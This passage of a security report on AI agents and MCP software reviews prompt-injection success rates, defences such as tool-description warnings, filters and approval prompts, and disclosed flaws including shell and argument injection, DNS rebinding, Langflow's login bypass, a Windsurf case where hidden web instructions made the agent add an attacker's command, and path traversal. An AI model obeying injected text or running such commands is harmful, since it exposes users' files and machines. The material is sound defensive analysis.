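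The low figure for Fable 5 excludes many runs that the provider's content filter stopped before the model produced any output. Counting all of these as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, though that surely overstates it.

Anthropic reports even lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which also reports that British and American government institutes helped develop the benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and it replaced an older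 test on which Claude models scored too well to be compared. In September 2026, Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on it.

Repeated attempts make prompt injection much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of series of ten and 63% of series of a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^n, which is 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, which suggests that some situations resisted nearly every attack while others gave way quickly. An attacker who can try many targets will look for situations where attacks succeed quickly.

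Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For the browser agent, the figure before safeguards was 31%. The same model's rate on Shaikh and Montaruli's fixed attacks was 1.5%. Part of the gap must come from the different tasks, but a fixed set of published attacks is also an easier test, and similar examples may have been in the models' training data.

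Most of these recent rates describe Claude because Anthropic publishes them. VentureBeat found no similar breakdown by type of use in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3. A model without published rates may be more or less safe than Claude. Independent tests are the better guide to how the models compare, but they tend to appear months after a model's release.

### SpellSmith: warnings and a second look

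Tool descriptions can also carry warnings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpellSmith, a defence built on this idea. It deals with non-malicious servers that have coding defects, such as a tool that passes its input to the command shell. If an attacker can get a model to send a dangerous argument to such a tool, the attacker may be able to run commands or read private files. Repairing the code takes work, so the researchers tried to make the model more careful instead.

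SpellSmith examines a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate what could go wrong. It then rewrites the description to state which arguments are risky, which type of weakness they might trigger, and which requests the model should refuse. Before each call, the model also has to check whether the call fits the user's purpose, whether the user appears to be authorised, and whether the arguments look dangerous. Of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, only 7% had a description with any security guidance.

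For the experiment, the researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at known defects in 45 servers. They counted a case as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt worked:

| Text added to the description | Success per case without review | Success per case with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| A general warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| A warning about the wrong weakness | 12.75% | 0.51% |
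| The warning SpellSmith chose | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The full defence cut the number of successful cases from 506 to 1. Most of the reduction came from the review, which cut the number to 25 when used without a warning. Surprisingly, the third row shows that a specific warning about the wrong weakness worked much better than a true but general one, and nearly as well as a specific warning about the right weakness. GPT-4o may have become cautious because the text sounded specific and alarming, regardless of its content.

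The researchers report no results for harmless tasks, so their figures do not rule out that SpellSmith blocks a good deal of legitimate work. A model that refused every call would score 0% on this test but be useless. The researchers also used only GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and did not let attackers rewrite their prompts after seeing the defence.

In this experiment, the attacker writes the user's message, and the server and its descriptions are trustworthy. SpellSmith would do little to protect Ana if the weather connector were malicious, because the connector's developer controls the text where the warning would have to appear. SpellSmith also does not repair the defect, and anyone who can send a request directly to the server bypasses the model and its warnings.

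Self-review also helped far less in another setting. When Birhan and colleagues had four models reflect on their progress before each action, average attack success fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%, and only Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently over repeated runs. Their prompt was general, whereas SpellSmith used specific questions about one call. Their attacks were also harder to spot, and the model could not see some of them. A review seems to help when the danger is visible in the call and the model is told what to look for.

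### Training, filters, approval and limits on access

The evidence is strongest for training, since the models' results in the November test differed by a factor of more than 100 while everything around them stayed the same. But training can't guarantee protection, and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. Even failed attacks can still do damage. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models in general-purpose agents outside MCP, only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present.

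Filters look for hostile text before it reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple filter that searches tool descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded content and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because honest developers also write phrases like "use the other tool instead". It missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as company policy and every attack that arrived in a tool's reply.

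Using a language model as the filter works better, though not reliably. Birhan and colleagues had one model scan the user's task and all tool text on behalf of four other models, which cut the success rate of eight types of attack from 80.6% to 41.2%. When Liu and colleagues tried filters based on Meta's Llama Guard, GPT-4o still carried out 84.4% of the attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, and the researchers concluded that filters can be counterproductive. That rise is only about three runs out of 160, so a safer conclusion is that the filter had no effect.

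None of those three tests used an attacker who adapts to the filter. Anthropic tested its browser extension against a stronger attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Against Opus 4.5, it succeeded in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Safeguards can evidently give some protection against a determined attacker, but the older set gave almost none, and its users would not have known this without such a test.

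Human approval lets a person review the model's decision before the action happens. Researchers have mainly measured whether applications include this step. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications let users switch tools or servers on and off in advance, while far fewer asked before each call. A fifth had neither control, so the model could run any connected tool without approval. The chat application NextChat, for example, passed the model's request straight to the tool and only logged it. ChatMCP, by contrast, showed a dialog box that the user had to answer.

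Majeed and colleagues did not study whether people answer such boxes well, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. An approval box shows the call but not the text that caused it, as Shaikh and Montaruli point out about the framework Agno. Ana would see a request to read a file, which is what she expects from a file connector. Some applications also offer to "always" allow a tool, and choosing this removes the protection for that tool. Approval should work best for rare and plainly unusual actions, such as running a downloaded program during a summary.

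Limits on access, by contrast, do not rely on anyone recognising an attack. If an agent has no tool that can send data out, even a successful injection cannot send Ana's files to a stranger. AG2's low rate is an accidental example. Its models generated the malicious calls, but few went through and the canary server received nothing. However, many useful agents need private data, text from strangers and a way to communicate, which together make theft possible. For those agents, limits can only reduce what an attacker can reach, for instance to one folder or one repository.

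### From the laboratory to deployed systems

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works once the hostile text has reached the AI system. Shaikh and Montaruli assume that their hypothetical victim has already installed the malicious server. Birhan and colleagues state that their rates do not measure real-world exploitability, which also depends on how common attacks are, what access they need and what they cost. Evidence of how often criminals try these attacks has to come from incident reports.

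The rates also depend on the scoring method and the mix of attacks, which users never see. Birhan and colleagues scored the same six attacks in two ways and got 76.7% with fixed checks of the logs and 83.3% with a judging model. In a separate check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same 1,892 trials and agreed on 84.2% of them. The mix of attacks matters even more, since adding ten attacks that are easy to resist lowers every model's score without making anyone safer.

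The experiments also don't show which models and permissions people use in practice. A company may run an old, cheap model behind a good filter, or a very resistant one in YOLO mode with access to everything. Even at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker whose text reaches 10,000 agents can expect about 20 successes. An agent that obeys half of all injections can do little harm if it can only look up the weather.

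## Disclosed cases of remote code execution

An attacker who can run code on a machine can do whatever the compromised program can do, such as copy access keys, alter files or install more software. The cases researchers have disclosed in MCP software show three ways attackers can run code. Some tools insert an argument from the model into a command. Some services are designed to run code and accept requests from anyone. Some applications let outsiders change the configuration that specifies which program to start.

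### Arguments that become commands

Many MCP tools are thin wrappers around older programs. The server starts the older program with an argument that the model wrote. The quickest way to do this is to paste the argument into a line of text and give the line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. But a shell gives some characters special meanings. A semicolon, for instance, ends one command and begins another. If a server builds the line `backup NAME` and the model supplies `notes.txt; OTHER` as the name, the shell backs up the notes and then runs `OTHER`, which is called command injection.

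*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a command injection flaw in Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. Bytebot has about 11,000 stars on GitHub and offers 16 MCP tools inside a Docker container, a partly isolated environment on the host machine. One tool writes given contents to a given file path. The server inserted that path into shell commands that began with `sudo`, which here ran them as root, the account with full rights over the system. It neither checked the path nor neutralised special characters in it, so a specially written path could end the intended command and start another that gave an outsider a remote command line with root rights.

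The attacker in this case only needs to get text in front of the model, for example by prompt injection. The model then picks the tool and fills in the path, so the attacker never contacts the server. Sun and colleagues note that the model may instead choose one of the other 15 tools, some of which do similar things, or rewrite an argument that looks malicious. Their system overcame both obstacles by rewording its requests and tracking how far each one reached into the server's code. A user who read all 16 tool descriptions would have found no sign of the defect.

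The container limits the damage, since having root rights inside it does not grant them on the host. But the container still holds whatever the agent is working on, which for a desktop agent may include documents and logged-in browser sessions. The researchers reported the flaw to the developers. The cleanest fix for a tool like this is to write the file with the programming language's own file functions, which don't use a shell.

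Some tools do need to start another program. Their developers can avoid the shell by passing the arguments as a list:

```
One line for a shell:   "git diff " + target
A list, with no shell:  ["git", "diff", target]
```

With the first form, a shell reads the whole line and acts on any special characters in `target`. With the second, the operating system starts Git directly and passes it the remaining items as separate arguments, so a semicolon in `target` is an ordinary character.

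A list doesn't control what the receiving program does with each item, though, as a flaw in Anthropic's own `mcp-server-git` (CVE-2025-68144) shows. The server lets a model work with Git, the version-control program. Its `git_diff` tool compares files with a version that the model names, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server passed this name to Git unchecked. Git treats an item that starts with a hyphen as an option, even if the item arrives in a list. The option `--output` makes Git write the comparison to a file of the caller's choice, overwriting its contents. The `git_checkout` tool also passed on its argument unchecked.

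The fix rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and checks that the name refers to a real version in the repository. GitLab lists 2025.12.18 as the first safe release.

MITRE's official record, *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), classifies this flaw as argument injection (CWE-88), which is distinct from shell command injection (CWE-78). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) instead lists it as command injection, gives its cause as "unsanitized shell execution", and offers an example in which shell syntax follows the `--output` option. The advisory doesn't mention a shell, and without one Git would treat the extra syntax as part of a file name.

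This distinction affects which repair works. He and colleagues conclude that wrappers like this should avoid the shell and call programs directly or through a library. That is good advice for bytebot, but alone it would not have fixed the Git flaw. They also recommend accepting only values known to be valid, which is much closer to what Anthropic did.

He and colleagues report CVE-2025-68144 as Critical, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, scores it 6.3, or Medium. That score is based on no leak of data but serious damage to files outside the server. The lower rating fits the advisory better. Overwriting a file can destroy work, but an attacker who wants to run code needs a further step, because Git writes a comparison of two versions into the file, not a script of the attacker's choosing. The flaw is therefore not remote code execution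 by itself, though it might serve as one link in a longer attack.

Clients can have the same kind of flaw as servers. OpenCode is a coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub. When a user connects it to a remote MCP server that requires a login, OpenCode opens a browser at the login address the server supplies. On Windows, a library OpenCode used for this passed the address to PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, without proper quoting. PowerShell could then run part of the address as a command, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026), a news report on work by the firm Pillar Security. A malicious server could therefore run code on a developer's machine during the login. The protocol's security guidance warns of this exact case.

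Versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 had the flaw. Version 1.18.33 began checking the type of address the server sent, but the researchers found this insufficient because an ordinary-looking HTTPS address can carry the hostile text. The important change was an update to the library, which now quotes the address correctly. Pillar recommends keeping untrusted addresses away from shells and passing them as separate arguments. This protection fails if the program receiving the arguments is itself a shell. For example, starting PowerShell with a list of arguments reintroduces the flaw if one of them is a command containing the address.

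Pillar reported the flaw at the end of August 2026. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". That would be a fair answer for a local server, but a developer who connects to a remote one has agreed to use its tools, not to let it run programs on her laptop. Anomaly fixed the flaw on September 28 but published no advisory and requested no CVE number. According to Poireault, the researchers warned that ordinary vulnerability scanners will therefore not flag the old versions.

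### Services that run code for strangers

An attacker needs no injection if a program runs code by design and does not check who sent the request. MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, had this flaw in versions before 0.14.1 (CVE-2025-49596). It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a helper program that starts the server under test. The proxy did not check that requests came from Inspector's page, so anyone who could send it a request could make it run any command. In version 0.14.1, the proxy generates a secret token when it starts and refuses requests that lack it.

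The proxy ran on the developer's own computer, which might seem to put it out of a stranger's reach. But the developer's browser runs on the same computer and executes scripts from every site she visits. Browsers limit what those scripts can do with the same-origin policy, under which a script can normally read replies only from the site it came from. The browser identifies a site by its protocol, domain name and port. DNS rebinding gets around the policy by changing what the name refers to:

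1. The developer visits `attacker.example`. Her browser looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), gets the address of the attacker's machine and loads a page with a script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that `attacker.example` now points to 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself.
3. The script sends another request to `attacker.example`. The browser looks the name up again and delivers the request to a program on the developer's own machine.
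4. The name has not changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

Rebinding requires the attacker to serve the page on the same port as the program they want to reach. An attacker who only wants to start a command may not need rebinding, because browsers will send some simple requests to other sites but don't let the page read the replies. Rebinding matters most when each step of an attack depends on the reply to the previous one, as in a full exchange with an MCP server.

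A local server can detect the trick because the request still names `attacker.example` as its destination, so a server that accepts only its own names will refuse it. A secret token also works, since the attacker's script cannot learn it. The official TypeScript development kit did not check the destination name by default (CVE-2025-66414), so a web page could reach local HTTP servers built with it. He and colleagues partly blame the early specification, which they say left several protections of this kind undefined.

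In July 2026 IBM disclosed that strangers could combine two flaws to take over an installation of Langflow, its application for building AI workflows, that used default settings. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* describes how the attacker first requested a session from Langflow's automatic login, which returned an administrator's token to any caller on the network. The attacker then used the token to submit Python code to a function meant to check whether code was valid.

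Langflow's validator ran part of the code it was checking. A Python function can have default values for its arguments, and Python computes them when it executes the definition, before anyone calls the function. For example, executing a definition that begins `def greet(name=look_up_name())` calls `look_up_name` immediately. Because the validator executed function definitions, an attacker could run a command by putting it where a default value belongs. The developers may well have believed that a definition was harmless until someone called the function.

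Automatic login, a convenience for one person working on one machine, becomes dangerous once the installation is on a network. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* adds that the token lasted 365 days and that Langflow's default settings let any website read its replies. Those settings exempted Langflow from the browser's same-origin policy, so a web page could steal a token from a visitor's local copy without DNS rebinding.

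Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected by the combined attack and scores it 9.8 out of 10. IBM told users to upgrade to 1.10.1. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* covers a similar flaw, which the company describes as an incomplete fix of an earlier problem. Langflow can offer its workflows to other programs as MCP tools. The code that decided which callers needed a key left out the default setting, "none", and with one optional component switched on, Langflow treated callers without a key as the administrator.

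### Configuration that names a program

Repairing the code validator would not have protected Langflow from a stranger with an administrator's token, because the token also opened the page on which users add MCP servers. To add a local server, a user enters the command that starts it. The official development kits represent this as a program and a list of arguments:

```
command: "python"
args:    ["myapp.py"]
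```

The official Python kit passes these two values to the function that creates a new process, according to code quoted by Cantina, a security firm. The kit can't check whether the program is an MCP server before running it. If it isn't, the kit reports an error, but only after the program has run, as OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out. Passing the arguments as a list gives no protection here, because whoever writes the configuration chooses the program itself.

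This is harmless when Ana edits the configuration on her own laptop, since she can already run any program there. OX Security, an Israeli company that sells tools for securing software, looked for applications in which somebody else could make the change. In 2026 it reported more than 30 such problems to developers. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes the affected products one by one:

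| How an outsider could set the command | Products | Response that OX lists |
|---|---|---|
| Through settings open to anyone who could reach the application | Langflow, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | No fix at publication |
| Through settings that required a login | LiteLLM, Bisheng, LangBot | Fixes in LiteLLM and Bisheng |
| Through the arguments of a permitted program | Flowise, Upsonic | A warning in Upsonic |
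| By altering a request to use an option missing from the screen | DocsGPT, Letta | Both repaired their hosted services |
| By prompt injection that made the agent edit the file | Windsurf | No fix at publication |

The login requirement did not always keep strangers out, since anyone could register an account on a Bisheng installation with open registration. The LiteLLM flaw was less exposed because the attacker had to be an existing user, but a user allowed to add a connector is not necessarily meant to control the machine.

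Letta, which hosts AI agents for customers, offered only remote connections on its settings screen, but its server still accepted local ones. The researchers clicked the button for testing a connection, intercepted the request, changed the connection type to local and added a command. Letta's production server ran it.

Flowise's developers had tried to prevent such attacks by permitting only certain programs and stripping special characters from the input. One of the permitted programs was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages and has an option for running other commands. OX bypassed the protection in one step by putting its command in the arguments. As with Git, an option made a permitted program dangerous. A safe allowlist has to fix the arguments as well as the program, or at least restrict them to values that cannot start anything else.

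In the Windsurf case, a coding agent changed the configuration. The victim copied an apparently normal prompt from a malicious website and pasted it into Windsurf. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received different content, with hidden instructions to add a new local server to the configuration file. Windsurf made the edit without showing the user what would change, then started the supposed server, which was actually the attacker's command. OX classes this as requiring no user interaction, which is slightly overstated because the victim had to visit the site and paste its prompt, though they had no chance to refuse the command.

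OX found related behaviour in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot. Those products asked the user for at least one approval before changing the file, and their makers do not count an approved change as a vulnerability. OX objects that the user may approve the edit without understanding it. How well approval protects the user depends on what the approval box shows. A Model Context Protocol proposal would require any client with one-click installation to display the exact command in full, including all arguments. The proposal addresses the kind of flaw found in the chat application Dive, where a link could change the configuration without sufficient confirmation (CVE-2026-23523). The fix that He and colleagues describe is to ask for explicit approval.

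OX's advisory lists five earlier CVEs of this kind that other researchers had found one at a time, including those in MCP Inspector, Cursor and the chat application LibreChat. OX added the claim that all of them had a single cause, in the development kits.

### The estimate of 200,000

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* puts the size of the problem at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". The announcement doesn't show how OX calculated the last figure. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a repost of an article from the technology site VentureBeat, reports that OX found the 7,000 by scanning and extrapolated the 200,000. That would mean nearly 29 vulnerable instances for every server found. The ratio could be about right, since many installations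 sit behind company firewalls, but readers can't check it without the method.

According to the article, the 7,000 servers were on public addresses and had the stdio connection type active. A scan can find applications that are able to start local servers, but it does not establish that an outsider can change their configuration, and some of the affected products required a login. The figure is therefore not a count of machines that a stranger can take over. The download figure is an even poorer measure of the number of victims, because it includes every use of the kits, and most developers presumably write the command into their program or leave it to the user.

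OX's direct tests, in which its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms, are better evidence. The researchers also used Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, to find 915 publicly accessible copies of Langflow, and showed that a copy with automatic login needed no password. Automatic login is the default, but some owners may have changed it, and OX did not report attacking all 915 copies.

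### Intended behaviour or a vulnerability

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX Security, the company said that the behaviour was expected, that the way the kits start local servers is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking any input they pass on. The MCP project takes a similar position in its *Security Policy*. According to the policy, a malicious local server can already run code "by virtue of being run", the stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants isolation has to supply it.

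Other organisations, including LangChain, NVIDIA and an Amazon project, also rejected OX's reports. Some said their products exist to let users run code. Others said they provide only a transport layer, and that developers who build on it must secure their own applications. Some pointed out that the code ran in a sandbox, away from other customers' data. OX accepts that a sandbox protects the data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine for free computing power or to disguise the origin of other traffic.

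The case for Anthropic's position is that the kit lacks the information to identify who made a request. It receives a program name and some arguments, which look the same whether Ana typed them or a stranger sent them through an unprotected web page. Only the application has that information. Many functions in ordinary programming languages also start whatever program a developer names, and when an application passes a stranger's text to them, security researchers usually blame the application.

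So many separate teams made the same mistake that the interface itself probably encourages it. A developer who adds a form for "new MCP server" may think it only collects connection details, like the address of a printer, when it actually lets the user run programs. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that the official kits are easy to misuse. A clear warning in the kit would be easy to add and might have prevented several of these flaws.

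OX's proposed remedies vary in strength. One is a setting with a name like "allow unsafe command execution", which developers would have to switch on before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. The setting would alert a careful developer, but an application that lets users add their own servers would have to switch it on and would be as exposed as before. An allowlist of program names would fail as Flowise's did. The strongest suggestion is for developers to define complete commands in advance and let users choose only among those. This would have stopped most of the attacks in the table, but users could no longer connect any server they like, which many want to do.

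OX's claim that a single change to the protocol would instantly protect every product built on it is too optimistic, because applications that need arbitrary commands would have to keep allowing them, and their developers would still have to check who may enter one. OX's own announcement advises those developers and their customers to keep such services off the public internet, treat outside configuration as untrusted and run local servers in a sandbox.

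A case is a vulnerability if the person who changed the configuration gained a power they did not already have. Letta's customers did, because they had accounts on a service and ended up running commands on the company's machine. Anonymous visitors to Langflow also gained such a power. Ana gains nothing by editing her own file. Coding agents are less clear, since the user has the right to run the command but the idea may have come from a web page. For them, the answer depends on whether the agent shows the user the command and asks for approval before running it.

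### Single cases and rates

A confirmed case proves that an attack works against a particular version in a particular configuration, which can be enough to refute a general claim. The bytebot case shows that a model's caution can't be relied on to keep hostile text away from a defective tool, and Langflow shows that even a well-known product may not be safe to put on a network with its default settings.

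We can't estimate from disclosed cases what share of MCP software has such flaws, because researchers choose what to examine and rarely publish a list of the products they found to be secure. They tend to choose popular software, where a discovery gets more attention. OpenCode's 218,000 GitHub stars are little help in estimating how many people used an affected version on Windows and connected it to a remote server they had no reason to trust.

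Developers' decisions also affect which cases enter the record. OpenCode's flaw got no CVE number, although Pillar considered it critical. OX's single design complaint led to more than ten CVE numbers, one for each product whose flaw was accepted as a vulnerability. The kits that OX regards as the cause got none. He et al. warn that their collection of 24 records is small and depends on what people happened to disclose.

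Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands, since its users asked for that. This rule is sensible for finding programming mistakes, but it leaves out attacks in which attackers use hostile text to steer the model to such a tool, and no repair to the server's code would prevent those.

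## Disclosed cases of path traversal

A path traversal flaw lets an attacker open files outside the folder a tool should stay in. This can give the attacker control of the machine even if the tool only reads and writes files and runs no commands. Researchers found this flaw in two of Anthropic's servers and in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers for other people.

### From a path to a file

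The operating system follows a path one name at a time. An absolute path such as `/home/ana/projects/notes.txt` starts at the top of the file system, `/`. A relative path such as `notes.txt` starts in the program's current folder. The name `..` refers to the folder one level up. If a name belongs to a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, the system continues from that location.

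Suppose Ana's home folder looks like this, and her file server should only use `projects`:

```
/home/ana/
    projects/
        notes.txt
        key.txt  ->  /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa
    projects-private/
        salaries.txt
    .ssh/
        id_rsa
```

The arrow marks a symbolic link. A server that only checks whether the path begins with `/home/ana/projects` accepts all four of these requests, although three of them lead outside the folder:

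| Requested path | File that opens |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/projects/notes.txt` | `/home/ana/projects/notes.txt` |
| `/home/ana/projects/../.ssh/id_rsa` | `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` |
| `/home/ana/projects-private/salaries.txt` | `/home/ana/projects-private/salaries.txt` |
| `/home/ana/projects/key.txt` | `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` |

### Why checks on the text fail

It is safer to refuse a path containing `../`, like the one in the second request, than to delete the `../` and use what remains. One of the faulty programs in MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry for path traversal, deletes only the first `../`, so `../../../etc/passwd` still leads up the directory tree. Deleting every `../` in one pass can also fail, because removing `../` from `....//` leaves a new `../`.

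The third request, which contains no `..`, exploits a flaw that Anthropic's filesystem server, the one Ana uses, had until July 2025 (CVE-2025-53110). The server resolved any `..` correctly, but then checked only whether the path began with the same text as the allowed folder's path. In *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, Beber describes allowing the server one folder, `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, and asking Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The server listed it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) calls this a "colliding path prefix" and gives 2025.7.1 as the version to install.

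This flaw exposes only folders whose paths begin with the same characters as the allowed path. Ana's server would stay out of `projects-private` if it compared paths with `/home/ana/projects/`, including the final slash. That check would not stop paths that use `..` to move up to a parent folder.

The text of the fourth request doesn't look suspicious because only the disk records where `key.txt` leads. Links also make it risky to resolve `..` by editing the path as text. If `projects/old` is a link to `/home/ana/archive/2024`, then on Unix systems `projects/old/..` leads to `/home/ana/archive`, but removing `old/..` from the text leaves `projects`.

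Anthropic's server did check where links led, but a mistake in its error handling undid the check (CVE-2025-53109). The server raised an error if a link's target was outside the allowed folder. New files also caused an error, because a path can't be resolved when nothing exists there yet, so the server checked the parent folder instead. This fallback ran after any error, including the one for targets outside the allowed folder. With Ana's `key.txt`, the server would have checked `projects`, which would have passed, and then opened the link.

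Beber demonstrated the attack with a link to `/etc/sudoers`, a file that determines who may act as an administrator. An unprivileged user created the link, and Claude, running on behalf of a privileged user, read the file. During testing, Claude noted that it had entered a folder that was not on its list of allowed folders and that this might be a security vulnerability, but it already had access by then.

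The attacker in this demonstration already had an account on the machine. An attacker without an account needs another way to plant a link, such as an archive that the victim unpacks. *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), from the US vulnerability database NVD, scores the flaw 7.3 (High) and lists it as link following (CWE-59), so anyone who counts path traversal flaws by their usual number, CWE-22, will miss it.

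A program can miss a path traversal sequence if it checks a path before decoding it. In a web address, `%2e%2e%2f` stands for `../`, so a search for two dots misses it before decoding. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* also lists null bytes, variant Unicode forms and separators that differ between systems, such as the backslash on Windows. MITRE recommends decoding before the check and never decoding twice. Decoding twice would turn `%252e` into `%2e` and then into a dot. Percent-encoding matters less for a tool that receives a plain file path, because `%2e` is three ordinary characters if the server never decodes it.

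Web addresses can bring a file path into a server where its developer didn't expect one. A tool in lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages, takes a web address, extracts the project number and adds it to a file path. Sun and colleagues found that the tool never checked that the value was a number. When they replaced the number with parent-directory steps (`../`), the model changed them back into a normal number, which hid the flaw. They then put the steps inside an otherwise normal address and asked the model to find out why a project's messages would not load. The model passed the address to the tool and displayed the contents of the file the path led to as part of its diagnosis.

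### Resolve, compare, open

A sound check has three steps, in this order:

```
root   = resolve("/home/ana/projects")
target = resolve(requested_path)
if target is neither root nor below it: refuse
open(target)
```

`resolve` gets the path's real location from the operating system, after following all links and steps to parent folders. The program also resolves the allowed folder, because its path may contain a link too. It then compares whole folder names, so `projects-private` no longer counts as part of `projects`. Finally, it opens the location it checked. The fallback in Anthropic's server failed at this last step because it returned the original path, with the link still in it.

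He and colleagues summarize the rule as "canonicalize then check containment", and say the check must use the same form of the path that the underlying tool will use. If a program changes the path after the check, by decoding it or adding a folder, it has to check it again.

When creating a new file, the program can resolve the parent folder and add the new name, but a link with that name may already exist and point to a nonexistent file outside the allowed folder. Writing through the link would create that file. According to *Security Report*, a GitHub issue filed against a different file server, Anthropic's server now creates new files in a mode that fails if a link is already there. For other writes, it puts the content in a temporary file and renames it into place, which replaces a link instead of following it.

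Even the correct order leaves a short gap between the comparison and the opening. Someone who can change files on the machine may replace a folder with a link during that time. SEI's *FIO45-C. Avoid TOCTOU race conditions while accessing files*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, blames the assumption that a name refers to the same file both times. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".)

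A program can close the gap by opening the allowed folder once and keeping a handle, a reference that stays attached to that folder even if somebody renames it. The program then opens everything else relative to the handle and refuses any link that leads out of the folder. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes a feature of the Go programming language that does this. According to Neil, the file interface of Node.js, the system that runs Anthropic's filesystem server, lacks the necessary functions.

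Even Go's feature had a flaw that let a link lead out of the folder. Its developers had assumed that the operating system would not follow a link if told not to, but it did when the name ended in a slash. Go fixed the flaw in 2026 (CVE-2026-39822).

How much of this a server needs depends on who can change its files. Neil considers careful path validation sufficient when attackers cannot access the local file system. Ana's server is close to that case because it runs on her own laptop, but unpacking an archive from a stranger could change that. A server that shares a folder with untrusted programs needs the stronger method.

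### A setting the server ignored

Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` has a `--repository` setting that names the repository the model may work in. Every tool call also contains a repository path. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a report by the security company that discovered the flaw, shows that the server used the path from the call without checking it against the setting (CVE-2025-68145). An attacker who could influence the model, for instance through a hostile README, needed only an ordinary absolute path to point the server at any other repository its account could open.

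He and colleagues attribute this flaw to "incomplete path normalization" and give `../another-repo/.git` as an example. That path would have worked, but their description implies that a check existed that an attacker could fool. They also rate the flaw Critical, while the official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), rates it Medium, with a score of 6.4.

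The repaired server resolves the requested and configured repository paths, follows any links and confirms that the requested repository lies within the configured one. MITRE gives 2025.12.17 as the first safe version and GitLab gives 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice. Anthropic first marked Cyata's June 2025 report as merely informative. It reopened the case in July, after a second report showed how to overwrite files and run code, and accepted it in September.

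That fix covered the argument that names the repository. The same server's `git_add` tool also takes a list of files, and it accepted file names containing `../` until version 2026.1.14, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*. Developers have to check every argument that becomes part of a path, and they can easily overlook one.

### From a file to an account or a machine

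The harm depends on what the tool does with the file. A tool that reads files can expose secrets, one that writes them can change what the computer runs, and one that deletes them can destroy work. In Anthropic's filesystem server, one faulty check exposed files to reading and writing.

Reading a file is most dangerous when it contains a credential, such as Ana's private SSH key. But in a prompt injection attack, the key at first reaches only the model's context, so the attacker does not yet have it. Cyata notes that its file-reading attack had no direct way to send the contents out, so the attacker would need another tool to retrieve them. An attacker who calls a remote server directly gets the file in the reply.

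The Smithery flaw shows how much access one credential can give an attacker. The attack did not involve a model. To publish a server on Smithery, a developer supplied a code repository with a configuration file, and Smithery built the server from the repository. One setting in the file named the build folder. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked credentials, discovered that Smithery accepted any value for this setting, including `..`.

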